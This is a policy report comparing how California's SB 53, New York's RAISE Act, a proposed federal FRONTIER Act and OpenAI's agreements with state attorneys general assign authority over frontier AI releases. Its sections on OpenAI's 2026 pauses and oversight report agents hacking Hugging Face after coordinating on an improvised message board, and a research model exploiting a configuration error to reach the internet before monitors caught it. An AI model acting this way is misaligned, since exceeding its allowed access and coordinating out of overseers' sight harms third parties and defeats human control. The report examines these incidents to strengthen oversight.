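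Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can use the channel. The tester clearly qualifies, but a salesperson who overhears the same conversation probably does not. Contractors are also excluded, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists their removal from the whistleblower protections among the late changes to the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the amendments that narrowed eligibility.

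Calling the protection an "illusion" seems too strong for the employees it covers. If a tester shows that reporting a danger contributed to being fired, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have fired the tester anyway. A court can also block a dismissal while the case continues. Other employees keep their ordinary rights under California's general whistleblower law. Contractors hired to test models have more reason to complain, since they may see the same results as staff.

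The state also learns about some problems directly, because a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Officials can then ask who approved what. But late amendments narrowed some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, so losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. This probably helps explain why the law did not cover the hack by an OpenAI agent in 2026. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the law's author, calls the omission a mistake.

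### New York's designated senior personnel

New York came closer to a mandate with the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required each large developer to have a safety and security protocol that, among other things, had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance".

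This was a modest requirement. The Act did not say what qualifications these people needed, whom they reported to or who could dismiss them, so a company could have designated its head of product. They did not have to sign anything, unlike the security officers covered by New York's cybersecurity rule.

The clause mattered more because another part of the Act prohibited a developer from releasing a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in specified ways. The designated people were responsible for compliance, which presumably included making sure that the company obeyed this ban. On Wednesday night, a designated head of testing could have told the chief executive that the release might be illegal and that preventing illegal releases was the head of testing's job. Although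 the Act did not give the head of testing a veto, it did provide a legal reason to take part in the decision.

The signed Act required the developer to review its own protocol once a year and to keep enough detail about its tests for an outsider to repeat them. It did not require an outside audit, although some accounts mention an audit requirement, including Kilpatrick Townsend's *From Transparency to Oversight*. An earlier draft printed by the New York State Senate would have required a yearly audit by an outside firm, including an assessment of the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", but the legislature dropped the audit before it passed the bill.

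Hochul signed the Act after negotiating a replacement for much of its text. Her approval memorandum described the replacement, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The legislature enacted the replacement in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with a framework requirement very close to California's.

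| | New York, as signed in 2025 | New York, as amended in 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named people inside the company | Senior personnel responsible for compliance | Three contacts for officials' questions | None |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Required outside audit | No | No | No |
| Anonymous reports that reach directors | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |

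New York seems to have dropped the clause on designating a person because California had no such clause. Kilpatrick Townsend notes that Hochul's stated aim was to bring New York closer to California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that this may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states at once. These are sensible reasons for the two states to use the same definitions and forms, but they do not show that designating someone was a bad idea. A developer could easily have designated a person in New York while following California's rules everywhere else.

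The amended Act requires a developer to give the state a first, second and third point of contact, who are responsible for receiving inquiries from officials. The contacts need no authority over the model, so a junior lawyer could be one of them.

### How a company's own words become enforceable

Both states can still enforce a company's allocation of authority if the company has written it down. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty, which only the state's attorney general can seek. This makes the company's own decision about who may release a model binding, at least to some extent, even though neither legislature has made that decision itself.

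A developer might publish a precise clause, such as "We will not release a frontier model until the chief risk officer has approved it in writing. Only the board's safety committee may overrule a refusal, and it must record its reasons." Or it might publish a vague one, such as "Senior leaders consider relevant safety findings, as appropriate, when making release decisions."

Suppose the chief risk officer (CRO) agrees with the head of testing and refuses to approve the model. The chief executive releases it on Thursday anyway, without asking the committee.

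If the company published the precise clause, the attorney general only has to ask for two documents, the CRO's approval and the committee's decision. Neither exists, so the company has broken its framework. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous, much as the FDA doesn't have to prove that an unapproved batch of tablets harmed anyone.

When the company releases the model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. It could face another penalty for a misleading statement if the report implies that the CRO approved the release, but an accurate report would disclose the violation to the attorney general.

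Under the vague clause, the company can produce a calendar entry showing that four executives discussed the test results for ten minutes. The attorney general would have to argue that ten minutes was not "appropriate", or that the executives had not really "considered" the findings. A court might agree if the executives had never opened the test report, but if they read it and disagreed, they did what the company promised in its framework.

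A developer's lawyers therefore have a good reason to prefer the vague clause. If two companies release equally risky models despite the same objection, only the one with a clear rule is likely to be penalized. Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley may similarly reward companies for staying silent about weak controls.

Even the precise clause may not deter a violation. In California, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and a chief executive might choose to pay it to release on time. The original RAISE Act also let the attorney general ask a court for an order to stop a violation, but SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties.

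The chief executive could also change the framework. Both states give a company 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so the chief executive might delete the CRO's veto one day, release the model the next and publish the new framework a few weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the company had to follow the old framework until it published the new one, and the laws do not clearly settle this. Either way, the company would have to publicly justify removing a safeguard just before a release, which might embarrass it more than the penalty would.

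The laws also put some pressure on developers to describe their governance in detail. A company that does not publish a "compliant" framework can face a penalty for that alone. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California asks how the developer "approaches" it. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thinks the choice of verb may make no practical difference, though "handles" might suggest a slightly greater expectation that the company does what it describes. The words "in detail" probably matter more, because a single sentence about senior leaders is hard to call a detailed description of how a company governs itself.

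Developers may have other reasons to be precise. If a company's American framework reuses the description of responsibilities it wrote for the EU's AI Office, California and New York could hold it to that description. Staff and customers may also want a clear rule, and some companies will write one because they intend to follow it.

The penalty applies only to what is in the framework. A developer could describe its governance briefly there and put the CRO's veto in an internal manual. The veto might work well inside the company, but overriding it would not by itself violate the framework.

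### Could New York's regulator bring the officer back?

The amended RAISE Act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services and lets it adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", a power that California lacks. The department also wrote the state's cybersecurity officer rule, so it has experience requiring a named person.

The office has three possible routes to a named person.

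1. It could interpret the framework requirement. Developers must describe their internal governance practices in detail, and the office could specify that the description must name whoever approves a release and whoever can overrule them.

2. It could add a question to a form. Every two years, each large developer must file a disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the office". The Act lists owners, addresses and contacts, but the office could try to add the executive responsible for the framework.

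3. It could require a report. The Act lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. A yearly statement of compliance, signed by an executive, might qualify.

All three would make the company disclose who is responsible. A rule that ordered a developer to appoint a chief risk officer, or to give that officer a veto, would be much harder to defend. The Act's specific examples of additional rules concern information, such as what a developer must report after an incident. A company could also point out that only months earlier the legislature had repealed a clause requiring designated senior personnel. A court might well conclude that the office cannot reinstate that requirement by rule.

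A disclosure rule could still help. If a company must name the person who approves releases, it has to choose one. The heads of product and testing would then argue over who that should be while the company was writing the framework, which is better than arguing just before a launch. Because the framework would name that person, releasing a model without their approval could bring a penalty.

### The FRONTIER Act

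Representative Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would apply similar rules nationally. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, though its supporters could reintroduce it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework would have to explain how the developer implements "internal governance practices", almost the same phrase as in California. But within 180 days of the bill becoming law, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and these would have to address every subject a framework must cover, including governance. New York's office may choose not to address governance.

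It is uncertain how strict the Under Secretary's minimum requirements could be. They could require a developer to name an executive who can stop a release, or only to describe its governance. A developer might challenge the stricter requirement by arguing that Congress asked developers only to explain their practices. But the Under Secretary's power to set minimum requirements is broader than anything in SB 53, and the bill has no recently repealed clause for the developer to cite.

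The bill would require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework and to sign the audit. The auditor would also assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. New York dropped the quoted words from its own draft in 2025. The bill does not directly require a named officer, and no executive would have to certify the framework as chief executives certify accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley.

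"Empowerment" is the more useful word. An auditor who took it seriously could ask whether the head of testing had enough computing power, who could dismiss them, and what happened the last time they objected to a release. The auditor would have access to records and staff, so an organisation chart alone would not be enough to answer these questions. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial stake in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, and the bill does not say which part of the company makes that choice. Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley does specify this for financial auditors.

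The company would publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Employees could then compare the report with what they had seen, and a finding that the head of testing had no real power would embarrass the board. The bill does not require the company to fix a weakness the auditor finds unless it also violates the framework or a federal minimum.

A second check would apply to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would go further than the yearly auditor, who mainly checks whether the company followed its own rules. This would make the vague clause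 less attractive, because a company could follow it perfectly and still get a bad report.

If a verifier found that the head of product could release a model over the objections of everyone who tested it, the process would run as follows.

1. The verifier sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot soften it first. It might recommend giving the CRO a veto.

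2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier what it has done or plans to do.

3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.

4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the government its response, including the verifier's opinion.

The verifier must report at least every six months. The bill's section on verification does not expressly order the company to adopt the verifier's recommendations, although the Under Secretary's regulations are to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". The company might therefore be free to reject a recommendation to give the CRO a veto, but its regulator would know that it had.

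Penalties would also be heavier than California's. A violation could cost $1 million for each day it continued. If a court treated an unapproved release as a continuing violation, leaving the model on the market for 30 days could cost $30 million. Ignoring a precise clause would then be much more expensive, but lawyers would have even more reason not to write one unless the federal minimum required it.

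In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could take the decision away from the developer by ordering it to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including the model's use inside the company. Anyone who willfully broke the order, or directed someone else to break it, could face up to ten years in prison. This penalty is the closest the bill comes to personal accountability. It gives executives a strong reason to obey the government in a crisis, but it does not affect who wins an ordinary disagreement about ambiguous test results.

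### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. It would probably displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, including any governance rules that New York's office had written. But lawyers could argue about whether existing obligations count as "new".

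California's anonymous channel might survive the bill, which restricts state rules about what a developer discloses to the state, the public or other people. The channel concerns what employees tell their own company. If it were lost, testers would have fewer ways to reach the board, because the bill has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

Illinois would also be affected. The American Enterprise Institute describes the Illinois law as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, like the laws of California and New York. Ziosi says SB 53 inspired the Illinois law.

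California may also go further on its own. In late 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator announced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). A limit on how fast a company may develop AI would take some decisions away from the company, but the company would still need to decide who has the final say over lawful releases.

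## OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California: a safety committee backed by state officials

State legislatures have let frontier developers decide who inside the company can stop a release. OpenAI gave up some of that freedom in October 2025, when it promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that a committee of directors would be able to halt any of its releases. In return, the two officials let it reorganise.

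OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit subsidiary, and in 2024 it planned to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

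Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how Attorney General Kathy Jennings spent a year examining the recapitalization plan with outside lawyers and a financial adviser. After prompting from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The states had leverage because they could have sued. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he had secured concessions and would "not be in court opposing" the final plan.

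### What the committee can do

Delaware's statement of no objection and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set largely the same conditions. Both concern the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board rather than the company's. The committee's chair must not be a director of the company. The first chair under the agreements is Zico Kolter, a computer science professor.

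The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This power goes well beyond the oversight role that the EU code gives a board committee. In the example of the Thursday release, the committee could still halt the release even if the head of product showed that the model had passed every test.

The agreements also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. Wishnick complained that the Fed's rules for bank risk committees lack an instruction of this kind. Such an instruction would be hard to enforce, though, because a director worried about a competitor can usually argue that an early release also serves the mission.

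California's memorandum adds that a contract between the nonprofit and the company will give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract, and the committee's power could depend heavily on its wording. If a release needs the committee's approval, the company must wait for a decision, but if the committee can only object, the company may release the model when the committee is slow to respond or does not know about the release.

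The committee had most of this power before the agreements. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, it included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and could only make recommendations to the full board. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee under Kolter. The memorandum says that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt a release. OpenAI could have dropped this arrangement at will before the two states obtained its promise to keep it.

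### What the committee must be told

Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, can observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He must also receive the information the company's directors regularly get, and anything else they receive about safety and security. These rights stop managers from briefing the company's board without informing him. But they don't help if managers tell neither the board nor Kolter about a problem, or haven't noticed it themselves.

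The company must also provide the nonprofit, free of charge, with the staff, technology and other support it reasonably requires for its mission. If the two disagree about how much support that is, the nonprofit's board decides. As written, these terms protect the nonprofit better than Regulation YY protects a bank's chief risk officer.

### How the states can enforce the terms

Either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. The memorandum sets no fines, but a court that found a breach might order OpenAI to keep its promise. Such an order would be much more useful before a release than after it.

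To catch problems early, Bonta's office can meet senior people from the company every quarter and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. OpenAI must also notify the office before making any material change to the safety committee's authority, although the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. Some larger changes, such as removing the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the company's directors, require 21 days' written notice. The attorney general can hire experts to review these larger changes at the nonprofit's expense. The memorandum does not expressly let him block a change, so he might have to persuade a court to block it.

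Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley also moved a decision from managers to directors, but Congress applied it to every listed company, while Delaware and California bargained with one developer that needed something from them. Their terms do not bind Anthropic or Google, and the states would have much less leverage over a developer that had never been a charity. However, the officials could write terms to fit OpenAI's unusual structure without waiting for a legislature to agree on which structure works best.

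### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 because Musk had waited too long to file it, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers critical of the restructuring, quotes Kolter as testifying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He also said that its questions and requests for data had held up a release many other times, and that nobody had pushed back.

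Most of the other functions in this report have left less evidence of disagreement than this. Kolter was describing his own committee, but he was under oath. His account suggests that the committee's questions before a final review may matter more than its formal power, because they caused delays more often.

Still, it is unclear which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. Some delays may predate October 2025, in which case the agreements with the states did not cause them. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it has not yet asked for anything very expensive.

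### Who decided on the 2026 pauses?

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in the months after Kolter testified. In July, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, it stopped certain research in which models could run code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

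On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold then and restarted on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain.

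OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the August pause in some detail but attributes every decision to "we", without mentioning the committee or any individual who made the decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes the chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, and a vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, explaining the changes. Research executives may have made the decision, but explaining it to reporters doesn't prove that they did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves such decisions to the company's leadership, so leadership probably ordered the pause. The committee may have encouraged it, approved it or simply heard about it.

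The next pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. No public record seems to show who ordered the pause or who ended it.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety reviews that a model must pass before employees can use it widely and again before its public release. OpenAI had delayed some models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because they were not yet up to its safety standards. EconoTimes' summary of the document does not identify who carries out the reviews or who can overrule them, but it reports that disagreements about whether to disclose a safety incident go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff.

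OpenAI has been more specific about emergencies. Under the August rules, its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Uncertainty leads to a pause, as in a drug factory. By November the system was pausing work automatically if a frontier research model reached the internet. A committee of part-time directors could not act that fast, but it could check that the emergency rules are strict enough and that staff follow them.

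It is also unclear whether the committee could have ordered the August pause itself. The agreements expressly allow it to halt a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models that OpenAI was still testing. However, the committee also oversees development, and a pause in training is arguably a "mitigation measure", so OpenAI would have had a weak case for refusing.

California's SB 53 may not have required the pause either. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, and that this document omits the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop further development at the critical level. The new framework applies its risk processes to models OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. If OpenAI had ignored its promise to pause, California might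 therefore have had no breach of the SB 53 framework to penalise.

### Doubts about independence and information

Critics doubt that the nonprofit's directors can stand up to a company they also help run. In September 2026, all ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including the rest of the safety committee. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The two newest directors run Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers.

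The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. It had not named one by September. A second director would help, but the agreements do not require that person to join the safety committee.

When the states announced the deal, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony partly counters this criticism, since the committee has evidently delayed some models. In 2026, a coalition asked Bonta to examine whether the nonprofit's governance and its adherence to the memorandum provide enough independent oversight of its assets, according to the Economic Security Project.

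The committee may also lack the staff to investigate on its own. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The nonprofit's board has the final word on what support it reasonably needs, so the directors may not have asked for staff, rather than being blocked by the company's managers.

The Hugging Face attack suggests how much a poorly informed committee could miss. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. One team noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance, and after the attack the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Kolter's right to see what the company's directors see would have helped little if the directors had not heard about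 the messages either.

A reorganization of the staff who assess catastrophic risks may have made it harder for the committee to get a complete picture of those risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July and divided the work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says that the research leaders for each subject all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. If they do, the committee can question one person about all the subjects, although she works for the company it oversees.

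OpenAI has given other replies to its critics, though few directly address the committee's independence. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), written five months before the agreements, accused opponents of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable purpose. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, which is the clearest public sign of the committee's involvement that summer. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain finds this worrying. But Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, so he may not have meant to deny its oversight role.

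Outside experts could give the committee better information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. If the committee can question the evaluators without managers in the room, it will depend less on what the company chooses to report.

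### California goes to court

On the same day, Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public; Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes this as an allegation of deceptive safety claims. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. If he is right, the memorandum's regular meetings and promise of "timely information" did not give his office what it needed.

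The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to other companies, so Bonta could have brought much the same case against a developer that had never signed a memorandum. He is also seeking civil penalties that the memorandum does not provide. Because the nonprofit is a defendant too, the case may reveal what its directors knew about the tests and whether the safety committee tried to stop them.

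## Would a mandate settle a dispute over releasing an AI model?

Suppose a frontier developer is due to launch a model in two weeks. Its published framework requires extra safeguards for any model that gives a novice "substantial" help in making a biological weapon. To test for this, the company asked 40 volunteers with no laboratory training to carry out a harmless procedure that needs some of the same skills. Nine of the 20 who could consult the model succeeded, compared with six of the 20 who had only the internet.

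The head of research says the model is below the threshold, since a gap of three people could easily be luck. The safety lead says the company cannot show that the model is below it. A trial this small cannot distinguish a model that gives no help from one that doubles a novice's chance of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 45%, the company would need about 320 volunteers, and the trial would take months.

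The head of research and the safety lead are both right about the statistics, but they disagree about the burden of proof. The head of research assumes the company may launch unless somebody shows the model is dangerous, while the safety lead assumes it must wait until somebody shows the model is safe enough. The framework doesn't settle this, because nobody wrote down how much help is "substantial" or how certain the company has to be.

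### The same dispute under six designs

Nobody wrote the older mandates with AI in mind, but a legislature could copy each of them fairly closely.

If a mandate copied the audit committee from Sarbanes-Oxley, independent directors would hire the outside laboratory that runs the trial and resolve any disagreement between the laboratory and managers over how to report the result. The chief executive would still decide whether to release the model. The safety lead could complain to the committee, which could pay for a larger trial or object to the company calling the model "below the threshold". But the head of research and the laboratory might agree on a phrase such as "no significant effect" before the directors saw anything, much as managers and auditors often settle accounting questions between themselves.

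A chief risk officer like those at large banks would tell both the chief executive and the board's risk committee that the trial was inconclusive. The officer could not block the launch, but the directors could tell the chief executive to wait, and no executive could lawfully keep the warning from them. A regulator could later read the committee's records to find out what the directors knew.

The safety lead has a much stronger position under the drug manufacturing rules. If the safety lead runs the quality unit, the company cannot release the model without their approval, so an inconclusive trial is enough to hold it back. The head of research cannot appeal to the chief executive, but can propose reworking the model, as a factory does with a rejected batch. The company might add filters that block questions about dangerous biology, or sell the model only to vetted customers at first. An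 inspector could later ask for the signed approval and the trial data behind it. The chief executive's remaining option is to replace the safety lead with someone more willing to approve the release.

A rule like the UK's Senior Managers Regime would make a named executive answer for biological risk and leave the company to decide who approves the launch. If the company names the head of research, the safety lead's best option is to send them a short email explaining what the trial cannot show. If the regulator later finds that the company broke a safety rule, that email would make it hard for the head of research to claim they took reasonable steps. A nervous head of research might delay the launch, or get a quick second opinion and launch on time. If the company names the safety lead instead, they may have to answer for a launch that other people approved.

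The EU code sets roughly the burden of proof the safety lead wants, because the company may not proceed until it has found the risk acceptable. But the chief executive can still decide that it is over the safety lead's objection, and the safety lead's main recourse is to contact the AI Office.

Under New York's amended law, the dispute depends on the company's own framework. The safety lead has a strong case for delay if the framework clearly requires the safety lead's approval, but a weak one if it only promises to consider test results. The version the governor signed in December 2025 left less room for vague promises because, according to the National Law Review, it required companies to state their compliance requirements specifically enough for others to readily determine whether they had followed them. The final law still requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours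 but has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An inconclusive trial is not a safety incident, so the state might never learn about it.

| Design | Who decides on the launch | What the losing side can do | What an outsider could check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit committee | The chief executive; independent directors choose the outside tester | The safety lead complains to the committee, which can pay for a larger trial | Who hired the tester, and what the tester reported |
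| Chief risk officer | The chief executive, unless the board steps in | The safety lead asks the officer to warn the risk committee | The committee's records |
| Quality unit | The safety lead, as head of the unit | The head of research adds safeguards and submits the model again | The signed approval and the trial data |
| Named executive | Whoever the company chooses | The safety lead objects in writing, which raises the named executive's risk of punishment | Emails and minutes, probably only after something goes wrong |
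| EU code | The company, probably through its chief executive | The safety lead argues that the safety margin is too thin, or contacts the AI Office | The model report and the record of key decisions |
| Amended New York law | Whoever the company's framework names, if it names anyone | The safety lead points to the framework, or tells the state about a breach | The published framework and transparency report |

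Only the quality unit takes the decision away from the chief executive. Under the other designs, the chief executive still decides unless the company has chosen to give someone else a veto. Those designs may still end the argument, since the chief executive can pick a side, but they make it easier to launch than to wait. A drug maker's quality unit gets much of its strength from the way drug factories work, and AI companies work differently, so it doesn't follow that AI developers need quality units.

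### A threshold is not a specification

The thresholds in AI companies' frameworks usually describe what a model might enable someone to do, rather than setting numerical limits as a drug's specification does. People can therefore read the same test results and disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026. Its policy then had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Similarly, in May 2025, it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for biological weapons, so it turned on stronger safeguards without deciding whether the model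 had.

The head of research and the safety lead could do the same. If the company added the extra safeguards now, it could launch on time without settling whether the model's help is "substantial". This is a sensible compromise if the safeguards are ready and work reasonably well, but it doesn't help if the company hasn't built them yet or the safety lead doubts they would stop a determined user.

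A threshold can also discourage the company from admitting that a model has crossed it. Anthropic's earlier policy tied its thresholds to expensive safeguards or even a pause. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company rewrote the policy in February 2026 partly because this had given it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. A drug maker faces the same temptation with a failing batch, as Intas showed, but an AI developer has more at stake in each decision because it affects the whole product rather than one batch.

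The thresholds also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the danger it was meant to track. A company has good reason to correct a threshold that measures the wrong thing, but the safety lead would be right to be suspicious if the head of research proposed defining "substantial" as "at least double" two weeks before the launch.

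Even a clear threshold is unreliable if the test is poor. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. In the hypothetical trial, the safety lead might ask whether anyone had shown the 20 volunteers how to use the model well. If nobody had, nine successes could understate the danger.

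### The model is already in use

Unlike a rejected batch of tablets held in a warehouse, an AI model can be dangerous before its release. A thief might steal it, or it might do something harmful during a test. The company's own engineers may also be using it every day, with several hundred of them writing code with it while the head of research and the safety lead argue about releasing it to customers.

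A mandate that covers only the release therefore comes too late for some risks, including attacks like the one on Hugging Face. In December 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found that external checks still largely missed the risks from using models inside the company before release. Some outside evaluators have since begun working inside AI companies, which could help cover those risks.

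A legislature could require approval earlier, for instance before training starts and again before employees use the model widely. But before training there is no model to test, so the safety lead would have to rely on forecasts and on the company's security. Each extra approval also gives the two sides another chance to argue. The law should probably require strong security before training, when the company can already measure it, and leave most questions about the model's abilities until there is a model.

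### The experts work for the head of research

The safety lead may also depend on the head of research for the evidence. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) notes that the people who develop a model often also evaluate it, particularly during training. These people have strong incentives to release the model quickly, and may play down a worrying result without realising it. Some companies have a separate team test the model again before release.

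Moving all the experts to the safety department would not fully solve this. The researchers who trained the model may know best how to get it to perform, so a test without them could miss dangerous abilities. The safety lead needs their help but should have the final say over how the company designs the test and interprets the result.

Independent experts are scarce outside the companies too, and the AI Office has only a small evaluation unit. Anthropic has argued that it could not have outsiders review its risk reports more broadly because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help such organisations get started, for example by committing to work with them. That seems right, since few people will set up a reviewing firm without the prospect of clients. But a reviewer with one or two very large clients would have the same reason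 to please them as an auditor who fears losing a contract.

A shortage of inspectors matters most for the quality unit design. A drug maker's head of quality can warn the chief executive about inspectors, but a safety lead who gives the same warning will be less persuasive if everyone knows an inspection is unlikely.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett thinks AI developers should borrow established risk management methods instead of inventing their own. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* applied the three lines model to AI developers, and Schuett's later paper focuses on the third line, internal audit. When Schuett wrote the later paper, public information suggested that none of the leading developers had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee.

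An internal auditor would tell the board how far to trust the company's answer on whether the model is above the threshold, but would not decide that question. Here the auditor might report that the trial was too small to answer it, or that the head of research's staff had both run and interpreted the trial. Part-time directors would struggle to discover either problem themselves.

The auditor would be even more useful before the dispute began. Two weeks is too short for a proper audit, but an audit six months earlier could have found that nobody had defined "substantial" or planned a trial large enough to measure it. The head of research and the safety lead could then have agreed on a number before either knew which side it would favour.

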